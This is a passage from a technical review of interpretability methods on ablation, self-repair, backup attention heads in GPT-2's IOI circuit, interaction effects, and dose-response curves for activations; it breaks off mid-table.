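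Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility. But it uses only the smallest set of changes and ignores how many such sets there are, as *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out. Suppose a network computes max(a₃, min(a₁, a₂)), with every activation at 1. Removing a₃ together with either a₁ or a₂ reduces the output to 0, so all three components have a responsibility of 1/2, even though a₃ is in both pairs and the others are each in only one.

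The paper's alternative is based on the Shapley value. In this network, a part's score is the proportion of removal orders in which the output first fails when that part is removed. This gives 2/3 for a₃ and 1/6 for each of the others, which better reflects their roles. However, both scores require knowing what happens when several parts are missing.

### Repair as an artefact of the replacement

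Some apparent repair may occur only because the ablation puts the network in a state it never normally reaches. Rescaling by layer norm is a side effect of arithmetic, and Rushing and Nanda warn that other examples may be similar. They had at first assumed that the models were built to repair themselves. Zeroing a head can raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been increasing it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

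Gong and colleagues tried the second remedy on IOI. After removing the name movers, they measured how much more each backup's removal mattered than in the intact model. When they fixed the normalisation at its original values, about 80% of this increase remained, so rescaling can't explain most of it.

Next, they removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference was 0.57 lower than when the backups could respond. Without the backups' response, the removal would therefore have lowered the logit difference by about 0.85 instead of 0.28, so the response prevented roughly two thirds of the damage. In another control, they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths. These removals did similar damage but did not trigger the same backups, so the response seems to depend on losing the name movers in particular.

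An experiment on vision models gives another reason to be cautious about single removals. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied networks that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating a running state. They replaced each block's output with its average. For comparison, they shuffled the resulting change among the numbers in the activation, which kept the size of the change but destroyed its relation to what the block had computed.

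In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. Most of the drop therefore came from the size and position of the change rather than the information lost. The test can detect lost information when it matters, since in DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones.

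Single removals had small effects, but removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded much less, so the blocks' content did matter when they were all missing. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, Kousar and Zia could reproduce most of the extra damage with shuffled changes that kept the two blocks' changes aligned, so extra damage from removing blocks together is not always evidence that they back each other up.

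### Repair in other models and tasks

Later experiments suggest that compensation is widespread but its causes vary. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found it in four instruction-tuned models as they judged whether statements were true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The paper argues, however, that the compensating components are already active before any removal.

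Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the paper checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Rushing and Nanda replaced a whole head's output with one from unrelated text, while the newer experiments moved the activations of one or two neurons towards their values on a matched prompt, which probably changes the length of the stream less. The newer result also comes from one task and one answer position, so it doesn't show how much normalisation matters in open-ended text.

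Models can also recover from damage to the prompt, but *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) treats this as a separate, though related, problem.

Gong and colleagues looked for repair beyond the name movers by removing S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads as well. In 12 tests, they measured how much each remaining head's importance grew after the removal and how much damage resulted from holding that head at its original output. The two measures were positively related in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Outside the well-studied case of the name movers, how much a head's importance grows is a weak guide to how much of the repair it does.

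## Removing components together to expose redundancy

A backup matters most when the components it replaces are missing. An analyst can therefore expose redundancy by removing several components at once and comparing the damage with the total from removing each one alone. Gong and colleagues did this for the IOI heads by setting their outputs to zero. The logit difference was 2.57 before any heads were removed.

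| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the joint loss is close to the sum of the single losses, but for the two groups together it is almost twice the sum. Removing the backups causes a loss of 0.30 when the name movers are present and 1.02 when the name movers have also been removed. A random set of 11 heads showed no such excess.

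### Splitting a joint loss into interactions

Let L(T) be the drop in the metric when an analyst removes all the components in a set T from the intact model. For two components, the interaction is again the joint loss minus the single losses:

I(1,2) = L(1,2) − L(1) − L(2).

For three, it is the part that neither the single losses nor the pair interactions explain:

I(1,2,3) = L(1,2,3) − L(1) − L(2) − L(3) − I(1,2) − I(1,3) − I(2,3).

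Continuing in the same way gives, for a group of any size,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) L(R),

where the sum runs over all subsets R of T and |T| is the number of components in T. The loss from removing a set is then the sum of its members' single losses plus the interactions of every group of two or more members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for activation patching, but it is an identity and holds for any network and any form of replacement.

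The four small networks below illustrate how this works. All activations start at 1, and removing a component sets its activation to 0. The last network appeared in the discussion of responsibility.

| Network | Single losses | Pair interactions | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 0 each | 1 | n/a |
| a₁ × a₂ | 1 each | −1 | n/a |
| min(1, a₁ + a₂ + a₃) | 0 each | 0 each | 1 |
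| max(a₃, min(a₁, a₂)) | 0 each | 1 for each pair with a₃, 0 for the other pair | −1 |

A positive interaction between two components means that removing either one has a larger effect once the other is gone. The interaction between a component and its bypass is negative.

In the third network, any one of the three parts is enough to produce the full output. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so an analyst who tested only individual parts and pairs would conclude that none of them matters. In the last network, the two pair interactions add up to 2, although the output can only fall by 1, and the three-way interaction corrects this double counting.

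The formula also works for groups if we treat each group as one component. For the name movers and their backups, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint loss.

### Too many groups to test

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The name movers and backups together make up a group of 11, and there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ possible groups of that size. Counting groups of all sizes, there are about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing every pair is feasible in a model this small, but the three-part network shows that larger groups can interact even when no pair does.

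One alternative is to search for a single influential group of components. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) give each component a coefficient between 0 and 1. At 0 the component keeps its own activation, at 1 it takes its activation from a contrasting prompt, and in between it takes a mixture of the two. They use gradients to adjust all the coefficients at once, with a penalty that pushes them towards 0 or 1 and limits how many components the search selects.

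In GPT-2 medium, this was 229 times as fast as a greedy search and did nearly as well. It did better than picking the components with the largest single effects. But it follows slopes, so it could still miss redundant components. In min(1, a₁ + a₂), turning either dial up slightly from 0 doesn't change the output, so a search that started there would stay there.

Wang and colleagues avoided a blind search because they already knew which heads moved names. Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, which generalizes this approach.

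### Removing a known set first

The analyst supplies a set of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers, and then ranks all the others:

1. Remove each candidate alone from the intact model and record how all the logits change.
2. Remove the whole known set and store the resulting logits as a new reference.
3. With the known set still missing, remove each candidate again and record how the logits change from the new reference.
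4. Score each candidate by the size of its effect in step 3 minus the size of its effect in step 1.

To measure size, let vᵢ be the change in the logit of token i and pᵢ the probability of that token in the intact model. The size is

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ,

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by how probable each token was. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities alone. For small changes, half of E(v) is approximately the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions.

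Suppose a₁ is the known part and we measure the size of an effect by its square. In the "either suffices" network, the effect of removing a₂ grows from 0 to 1 once a₁ is gone, so a₂ scores 1. In the "both needed" network, the effect falls from 1 to 0, so a₂ scores −1. An irrelevant part scores 0 in both networks.

The result depends on which components are in the known set, which is removed first. With three redundant parts, removing only a₁ first reveals nothing, because a₂ and a₃ can still replace each other. In the IOI circuit, however, the method worked about as well with one name mover in the known set as with all three. Adding unrelated heads to the set made the ranking worse.

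The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all interactions that include the candidate and at least one member of the known set. With three name movers, each candidate has seven such interactions: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The method measures their sum without calculating each one, so it can't detect interactions that cancel out.

The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of candidates. For the 141 heads left after excluding the name movers, the method takes 283 forward runs per prompt, plus the original run. Scoring every head on 48 prompts took Gong and colleagues about six seconds in GPT-2 small and six minutes in Llama-3.1-8B.

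### Why the intact model may not be enough

The same paper proves that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Consider

F = q + (1 − q)b,

where q is the contribution of the known set and b is the activation of a backup. A third component has activation n, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. All three start at 1.

| Measurement | Backup b | Irrelevant component n |
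|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Slope in the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on removal from the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on removal after q is gone | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows are the same for both components, so any score calculated from those rows must also be the same. Only the last row differs, and measuring it requires removing q.

The proof covers only scores based on each component's own activation, slope and single removal effect, not every possible measurement of the intact model. In this example, changing q alters the slope for b but not the slope for n, so a second derivative involving two components would tell b and n apart. This doesn't always work, because every derivative of min(1, a₁ + a₂) is zero at the starting point.

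Real backups also attend to names even when the model is intact, and the amount of attention from the final "to" to the indirect object separates the documented backups from other heads very well. An analyst who knows what task a backup would take over can look for that kind of evidence without removing anything.

### Finding the documented backups

Gong and colleagues tested how highly different scores rank the eight backup name movers among the 141 candidates. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

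| How the effect of each head is measured | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Full removal | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

The bottom right value is for conditional co-ablation. GradDrop, the gradient method that blocks one layer at a time, does almost exactly as well when the researchers take the same difference. With every measurement method, comparing the two states raised the AUC by at least 0.26 over using the intact model alone. In the last column, the choice between gradients and full removal changed the AUC by only 0.03.

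Whether the name movers are present when an analyst measures a head therefore matters much more here than how much the analyst changes that head. A gradient taken in the intact model misses backups because they contribute little there, not because it describes a small change. Plain gradients also suit large models, because measuring them with and without the name movers takes two forward and two backward passes per prompt instead of 283 forward runs, although the analyst still has to remove the name movers in full for the second measurement.

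If we measure each head's effect only after the removal, heads that were already important still rank high. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model moves them down. Dividing by that effect instead worked even better on this task, with an AUC of 0.984.

Single removal performs poorly partly because it sets activations to zero. Using averages instead raised the AUC of single removal from 0.603 to 0.753 and that of conditional co-ablation from 0.941 to 0.974. An earlier version of the paper gave 0.33 for single removal and 0.82 for GradDrop in the intact model, so the intact-state scores depend heavily on the details of the experiment.

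The test also favours methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups that way. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to the indirect object and copy it but contribute little to the answer. They found five, three of which were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation ranked these five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removal. But ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers across prompts gave an AUC of 0.955 on this list and 0.93 on the original one.

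Despite the high AUC, the top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 included six. Some of the other heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues left out, since their cutoff was arbitrary.

To test this, the researchers removed the name movers together with the top eight heads, then removed the name movers together with the documented backups, and compared the results. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average. With eight random heads in place of the top eight, they were 1.24 apart, so the match is not as close as the paper suggests. The models' full predictions matched better, with a divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

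Results in other models are also less decisive. In eight models from six families, the researchers removed the four main induction heads and ten others, then measured how well the model predicted a repeated sequence. The ten heads selected by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in all eight models. Averaged over the families, the co-ablation heads did 6.7 times as much damage as random heads, but the ten that GradDrop selected from the intact model did 6.9 times as much. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accounts for much of both averages.

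### Knocking out groups of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed groups of heads, but replaced each head's output with its output on a matched prompt that used three unrelated names. Over 1,000 prompt pairs, they found the following losses in the logit difference.

| Heads removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the IOI circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

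Removing every head did less damage on average than removing only the circuit (3.68 versus 4.75), and the same was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The average damage from removing only the heads outside the circuit was 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5.

Replacing every head's output with its output from the matched prompt makes the model's output at "to" identical to its output for that prompt. Both prompts have the same word in that position, so after the replacement the MLPs receive no information about Mary or John. The loss of 3.68 is therefore the whole difference between the two prompts.

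Removing only the circuit lowers the logit difference by more than that because the other heads still process the original sentence, and without the circuit they push the model towards "John". Removing these other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed.

Dividing the loss from removing the circuit by the total difference would attribute 129% of the behaviour to the circuit. The excess over 100% comes from what the remaining heads do without the circuit, not from anything extra that the circuit contributes in the intact model.

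Smaller groups interact in several ways. In this table, the last effect is the loss from removing the head after removing the component or group in the second column. A negative effect means that removing the head helps.

| Head | Removed first | Effect in the intact model | Effect afterwards | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup 10.2 | Name movers | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Backup 11.2 | Name movers | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
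| Backup 10.10 | Name movers | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Induction head 5.5 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | 1.08 | 0.58 | −0.50 |
| Negative name mover 10.7 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | −1.25 | −0.62 | 0.63 |

Head 10.2 takes over when the name movers are removed. Head 5.5 supplies a signal that head 8.6 uses, so removing head 5.5 has less effect when head 8.6 is already missing. The same is true of all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that detects the repeated name.

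A positive interaction is evidence of redundancy only if both components help in the intact model. Head 10.7 has the largest positive interaction in the table, but it harms the answer and does less harm when head 8.6 is missing, so it isn't a backup for head 8.6.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found redundancy between MLPs too. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, removing MLP 1 reduced performance by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 reduced it by 0.517, but removing both reduced it by 1.107. The two separate reductions add up to 0.891, about a fifth less than the reduction from removing both.

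### Do the backups really take over?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, of the four backup heads that behave like name movers, three (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) have about the same removal effect whether or not the name movers are present. The effect of the fourth, head 10.6, grows by only 0.10 when the name movers are removed, although one would expect all four to matter more. Most of the gain comes from heads 10.2 and 11.2, which normally copy both names or favour the subject.

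This is compatible with the strong recovery of backups by Gong and colleagues, because a group of heads can take over even if some of its members don't. Both papers find that removing a backup matters more once the name movers are missing. Averaged over all eight heads, the loss in logit difference rises from 0.05 to 0.10 in the experiments of Gong and colleagues, and from 0.06 to 0.19 in those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

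The methods also differ in ways that could change the results for individual heads:

| | Gong and colleagues | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Zero | The head's output on a matched prompt with unrelated names |
| Measurement used to compare heads | Size of the change in all logits | Signed change in the difference between two logits |
| Result | How well a ranking separates the eight backups from other heads | How much the effect of each backup changes |

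The choice of measurement probably matters a lot. Gong and colleagues report that less than 1% of each backup's measured effect lies in the direction that separates "Mary" from "John". A head could therefore get a high score by greatly changing other logits while hardly affecting the logit difference.

A head's signed effect can rise while the size of that effect falls. When the name movers are removed, head 11.2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Its signed effect rises by 0.60, the largest gain of any head, but the size of the effect falls. A score based only on size would therefore make the head look less important than before.

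The replacement could also matter, because zeroing deletes the information that a name comes next, while values from a matched prompt preserve it. Gong and colleagues got similar rankings with averages and random draws, which suggests that zeroing alone doesn't explain the disagreement, but they didn't test matched prompts. Calculating both measurements with both replacements would show whether the replacement matters.

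A head's direct contribution to the answer can grow by more than the effect of removing it. When the name movers are removed, the backups' combined direct contribution rises by 1.11, but the sum of their individual removal effects rises by only about 0.45. The difference arises because later components compensate for the loss of a backup, as they do for the loss of a name mover.

### When joint damage is not redundancy

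Large damage from joint removal can also result from scoring answers as right or wrong. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models that process images and text on questions where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. It removed a group of heads that promote the learned answer, first together and then one at a time. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed didn't change when any single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

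Purely additive effects could produce these percentages, which the paper treats as a measure of redundancy. Suppose the learned answer leads by 5 logits and each of 21 heads contributes 0.5 to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 4.5, so the answer stays the same. Removing all 21 lowers the lead by 10.5 and changes the answer, even though no head has replaced another and their effects on the logits don't interact.

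In the real models, removing a single component lowered the lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits. The 21 heads that Qwen-VL 7B uses may therefore each contribute part of the lead without being redundant. Detecting redundancy would require comparing the fall in the lead after joint removal with the sum of the falls after single removals.

A similar problem affects the sorting models described earlier. Some of their components have large gradients but little effect when removed individually. Removing these components together lowered accuracy by 43.8 percentage points, about 14 times the average loss of 3.1 points from removing one. It would be fairer to compare the joint loss with the sum of the individual losses, which depends on the number of components removed.

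*The Gradient-Causal Gap* (Ye, 2026) describes the same kind of experiment and reports 36 such components in ten sorting models, or 3.6 per model. If the number per model was similar in the joint-removal experiment, the single losses would add up to about 11 points. The joint loss would then be about four times their sum, which is still a large excess but much smaller than fourteenfold.

Some of the excess may come from how Ye selected the components. Among the model's 20 components, each selected one ranked at least six places higher by gradient size than by removal effect. Choosing components with small removal effects lowers the sum of the single losses, especially if some losses look small by chance. Measuring the selected components again on new lists would remove this bias.

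The way Ye measured accuracy could also contribute to the excess. The models trained on lists of three to seven numbers and were tested on lists of eight to eleven. An answer counted as correct only if the entire output was right. Several small reductions in the model's preference for the correct numbers could each leave most answers unchanged but make them wrong when combined, as in the example with 21 heads. Measuring the score for the correct numbers instead of accuracy would show how much of the excess remains without this threshold.

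The effect of removing the selected components also varied widely between models. On lists of the lengths used in training, it changed accuracy by at most 9 points in eight of nine sorting models, and improved it in five of those eight. In the ninth, accuracy fell from 91% to 52%. In another test, on longer lists, removing two of one model's five selected components raised accuracy from 65% to 68.5%. Testing only that pair would not have revealed redundancy, even if the five components could replace one another.

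## Measuring intermediate sizes of change

A gradient measures the very start of a change to an activation, and a removal measures its end. When the two disagree, an analyst can find out what happens in between by moving the activation in steps and running the model at each one. As before, let a be the clean activation and a + d its replacement. The metric along the way is

g(t) = F(a + td).

At t = 0 the model is intact, at t = 1 the replacement is complete, and larger values of t push the activation further in the same direction. A plot of g against t is a dose-response curve. Its slope at t = 0 is the gradient estimate, and its change from t = 0 to t = 1 is the removal effect.

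Each point on the curve takes one forward pass per prompt. That is too slow for a first search through thousands of components, but practical for the few that turn out to matter.

### Reading the shape of a curve

The table shows the output of five small networks, most of which appeared earlier. The activation starts at 1, or at 11 in the threshold network, and reaches 0 at t = 1.

| Network | t = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
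|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: a | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Saturation: sigmoid(10a − 5) | 0.993 | 0.924 | 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Late backup: a + max(0, 0.8 − a) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Threshold: max(0, x − 10) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either suffices: min(1, a₁ + 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the curve is straight, the gradient estimate matches the effect of removal. If it starts flat and then gets steep, as in the saturation network, the estimate is too small. If it starts steep and then flattens, the estimate is too large. The late backup and threshold networks both have this last shape, although only the late backup network contains a second component that takes over. The curve shows where along the path the effect occurs, but the analyst also has to record what later components do at each step to find out why.

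In the "either suffices" network, the curve is flat up to full removal, so both measurements are zero. The output falls only at t = 1.5, where the other part can no longer make up the shortfall. There may be no input that produces activations this far out, so a bend there is a reason to try removing components together rather than evidence of redundancy in itself.

Averaging over prompts can hide the shape of the individual curves. Suppose the output drops suddenly from 1 to 0 on every prompt, but at different values of t, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average curve is then a straight line, even though the slope at the start is zero on almost every prompt. It therefore helps to look at curves for single prompts as well as the average.

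Bent curves also occur in language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits a model's activations into many directions, called latents, with only a few active at once. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Lindsey in which removing a latent affected performance much more than doubling it. A gradient estimate would give those two changes effects of the same size. Lindsey also found that weakening a latent changed the output almost as much as removing it, which suggests a curve that is steep at first and then flattens.

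### Activation plateaus

Several studies have traced such curves for the whole residual stream at one token position. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the stream near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping its length fixed. For streams from real text, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by about two thirds of its length. This flat stretch is called an activation plateau. Randomly generated vectors had no plateau around them.

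Heimersheim and Mendel measured the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its slope is always zero at the starting point, so any smooth model would show some flatness there. This is also true for random vectors, so the comparison with them is more informative than the flatness alone. Heimersheim cautioned that the result might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unnatural activations.

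In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token, from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They then measured how far the final residual stream moved. Nothing in the definition of this distance makes its curve start flat. For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" and "in", the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them. For prompts about "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was nearly straight. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions also jumped when the prompts were dissimilar.

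Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models gave nearly straight curves. Janiak and colleagues measured the steepest slope of each curve separately, so averaging doesn't explain the sharpening. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter, and the jumps sharper, with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without layer norm. The MLPs' outputs responded weakly to small changes in their inputs on a plateau, and much more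 strongly at the boundary.

This gives another reason, besides layer norm, why gradient estimates are poor for the residual stream as a whole. Real activations tend to sit on plateaus, where the slope is small, so the estimate will be too small if the replacement lies across a boundary. The estimate can still agree with ablation for a single head, which is usually a small part of the stream. If removing the head leaves the stream on the same plateau, the slope and the removal effect are both small. Removing several heads together might then move the stream across a boundary that removing any one of them wouldn't reach. The plateau experiments didn't test this, but it would make components look redundant even if none of them compensated for another's removal.

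The size of a plateau also depends on the direction of the change. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving towards another real activation altered the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Heimersheim became less confident in this result after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced better random directions for comparison.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested six models of about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They compared directions that represent one concept, such as the average difference between "He ran home" and "She ran home" sentences, with mixtures of two such directions. Perturbations along the mixtures had to be larger to leave the plateau. The exponent of about 2.3 that they fitted to the plateau's edge implies that the perturbation must be only about 5%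 larger for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions. Random directions showed almost no such difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think that models suppress small disturbances because they store more concepts than they have dimensions, which makes the concepts interfere with one another.

### A common scale for replacements

The value of t depends on which replacement the analyst has chosen, so it can't be used to compare zero ablation with a swap. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, defines a scale that can. Let a be an activation on one prompt and a′ its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

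λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose that the clean value is 3 and the contrasting value is 1, so that m = 2 and Δ = −2.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Average, if it is 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Contrasting value | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

At dose 0 the activation no longer favours either answer, and at dose −1 it favours the wrong one as strongly as it originally favoured the right one. Zero ablation takes the activation outside the range that the pair produces. If d is the swap to the contrasting value, then λ = 1 − 2t, so zero ablation corresponds to t = 1.5.

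The dose from a fixed replacement varies from pair to pair. For a pair with values of 2.2 and 1.8, an average of 2.4 gives a dose of 2, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, replacing an activation with its average gave doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. For name mover 9.6 on IOI, the typical dose from averaging was close to 0, but 40% of the pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1, compared with only 8% for name mover 9.9.

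The formula applies directly only to a single number, such as a neuron's activation. A head's output is a vector, and zero or an average usually doesn't lie on the line between the head's outputs on two prompts. The paper extends the idea by giving each later component its own dose, based on the direction that component reads, but this assumes the later response is linear.

### How later components respond to the dose

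Ahmad and colleagues used the scale to study self-repair in their four instruction-tuned models, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The metric was the average logit of the right answer's variants minus the average logit of the wrong answer's variants. In each model, one or two neurons formed a core that carried much of the signal. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the metric by 53% to 57%.

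The researchers then measured the contributions of later components at each dose:

1. Set the core neurons to the chosen dose on the original statement.
2. Set them to the mirror-image value on the partner statement, equally far from the midpoint on the other side.
3. Replace the later component's activation on the original statement with its activation on the partner.
4. Record how much the metric falls. This is the later component's contribution at that dose.

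They fitted the contribution with a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal disappears, and they call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it contributes less, and they call it a relay.

One example is neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, which raises the logit of "wrong". The figures below are averages over true and false statements.

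| Dose of the core | Measured contribution | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −1.07 | −0.94 |
| −1 (full swap) | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| −3 | 1.63 | 1.96 |
| −5 | 1.88 | 3.42 |
| −7 | 1.97 | 4.87 |

The neuron works against the right answer in the intact model but supports it after a full swap. Beyond that point its response saturates, and the line greatly overestimates its contribution.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions across the four models, where a direction is a neuron or one direction in the output of a head or an MLP. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. They fitted the lines at doses 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variance at these new doses in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, and about 90% in Llama and Qwen.

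Only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their line past a full swap, so the lines can't be relied on for zero ablation at dose −2 or for an average that lands at dose 5. The researchers also chose the directions because their weights linked them to words such as "true" and "fake", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ among other components. It is not known whether the pattern holds beyond this one task and answer position.

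### The same test on IOI

Ahmad and colleagues then ran a test on GPT-2 small and IOI, using components that other people had chosen. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the names in 300 pairs of prompts. Ten of the heads they considered are in layers 10 and 11, where changes to the core can reach them.

| Head | Group | Slope | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Line |
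| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Line |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Line |
| 11.6 | Not in the original circuit | −0.058 | Line |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Line |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Line |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Line |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | Curved |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No reliable change |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No reliable change |

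The paper labels head 11.6 a backup name mover, but it isn't one of the eight in the original circuit. Seven of the ten heads each follow a line with a negative slope. The copy-suppressing head 10.7 has by far the largest slope. Among the backups, 11.2 and 10.2 have the largest slopes, and their effects also grew most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers.

Head 11.10 was the exception. Its contribution first fell and then rose as the core's signal weakened. Much of the core's influence on 11.10 passes through head 10.7. When the researchers included 10.7 in the core, so that it too followed the chosen dose, 11.10's response became nearly linear. A nonlinear response can therefore come from a component between the ones being changed and the one being measured.

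### Standing opposition or dormant backup

According to Ahmad and colleagues, later components already oppose the core in the intact model, and removing the core also removes the opposition. They conclude that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that become active when the primary ones fail.

Two small networks show why the difference matters. In both, a component contributes a directly, with a = 1 in the intact model, and a later component responds to it. In the first, the later component always subtracts 60% of the signal:

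F(a) = a − 0.6a.

In the second, it does nothing until a falls below 0.6 and then makes up the shortfall:

F(a) = a + max(0, 0.6 − a).

| a | Counterweight's contribution | Loss of output | Backup's contribution | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.48 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

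In both networks, removing the component takes away a direct contribution of 1 but lowers the output by only 0.4. Self-repair is 0.6 in both, so a removal experiment can't tell them apart, but the gradient can. With the counterweight, the gradient estimate of the drop is also 0.4, because the slope already includes the later component's response. With the backup, the estimate is 1. If all self-repair worked like the counterweight, a component's total effect would be smaller than its direct effect, but the gradient estimate would still match the effect of removal.

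The straight-line fits are weaker evidence for standing opposition than they first appear. Suppose a later component's measured contribution is zero from dose 1 to dose 0 and then rises steadily until dose −1. A line fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 would explain 89% of the variance at ½ and −½, which is within the range that Ahmad and colleagues report. They acknowledge that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't establish that it is linear, and a quadratic curve predicted the new doses considerably better than a line. It would have done worse if most contributions bent sharply at dose 0, so the average responses are probably gentle curves.

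Comparing each statement with its mirror image causes a more serious problem. The core values in the earlier example were 3 and 1. Suppose a later component outputs max(0, 2 − core) and adds this to the metric. At dose λ, the core is 2 + λ on the clean prompt and 2 − λ on the contrasting one.

| Dose | Output on the clean prompt | Output on the contrasting prompt | Measured contribution |
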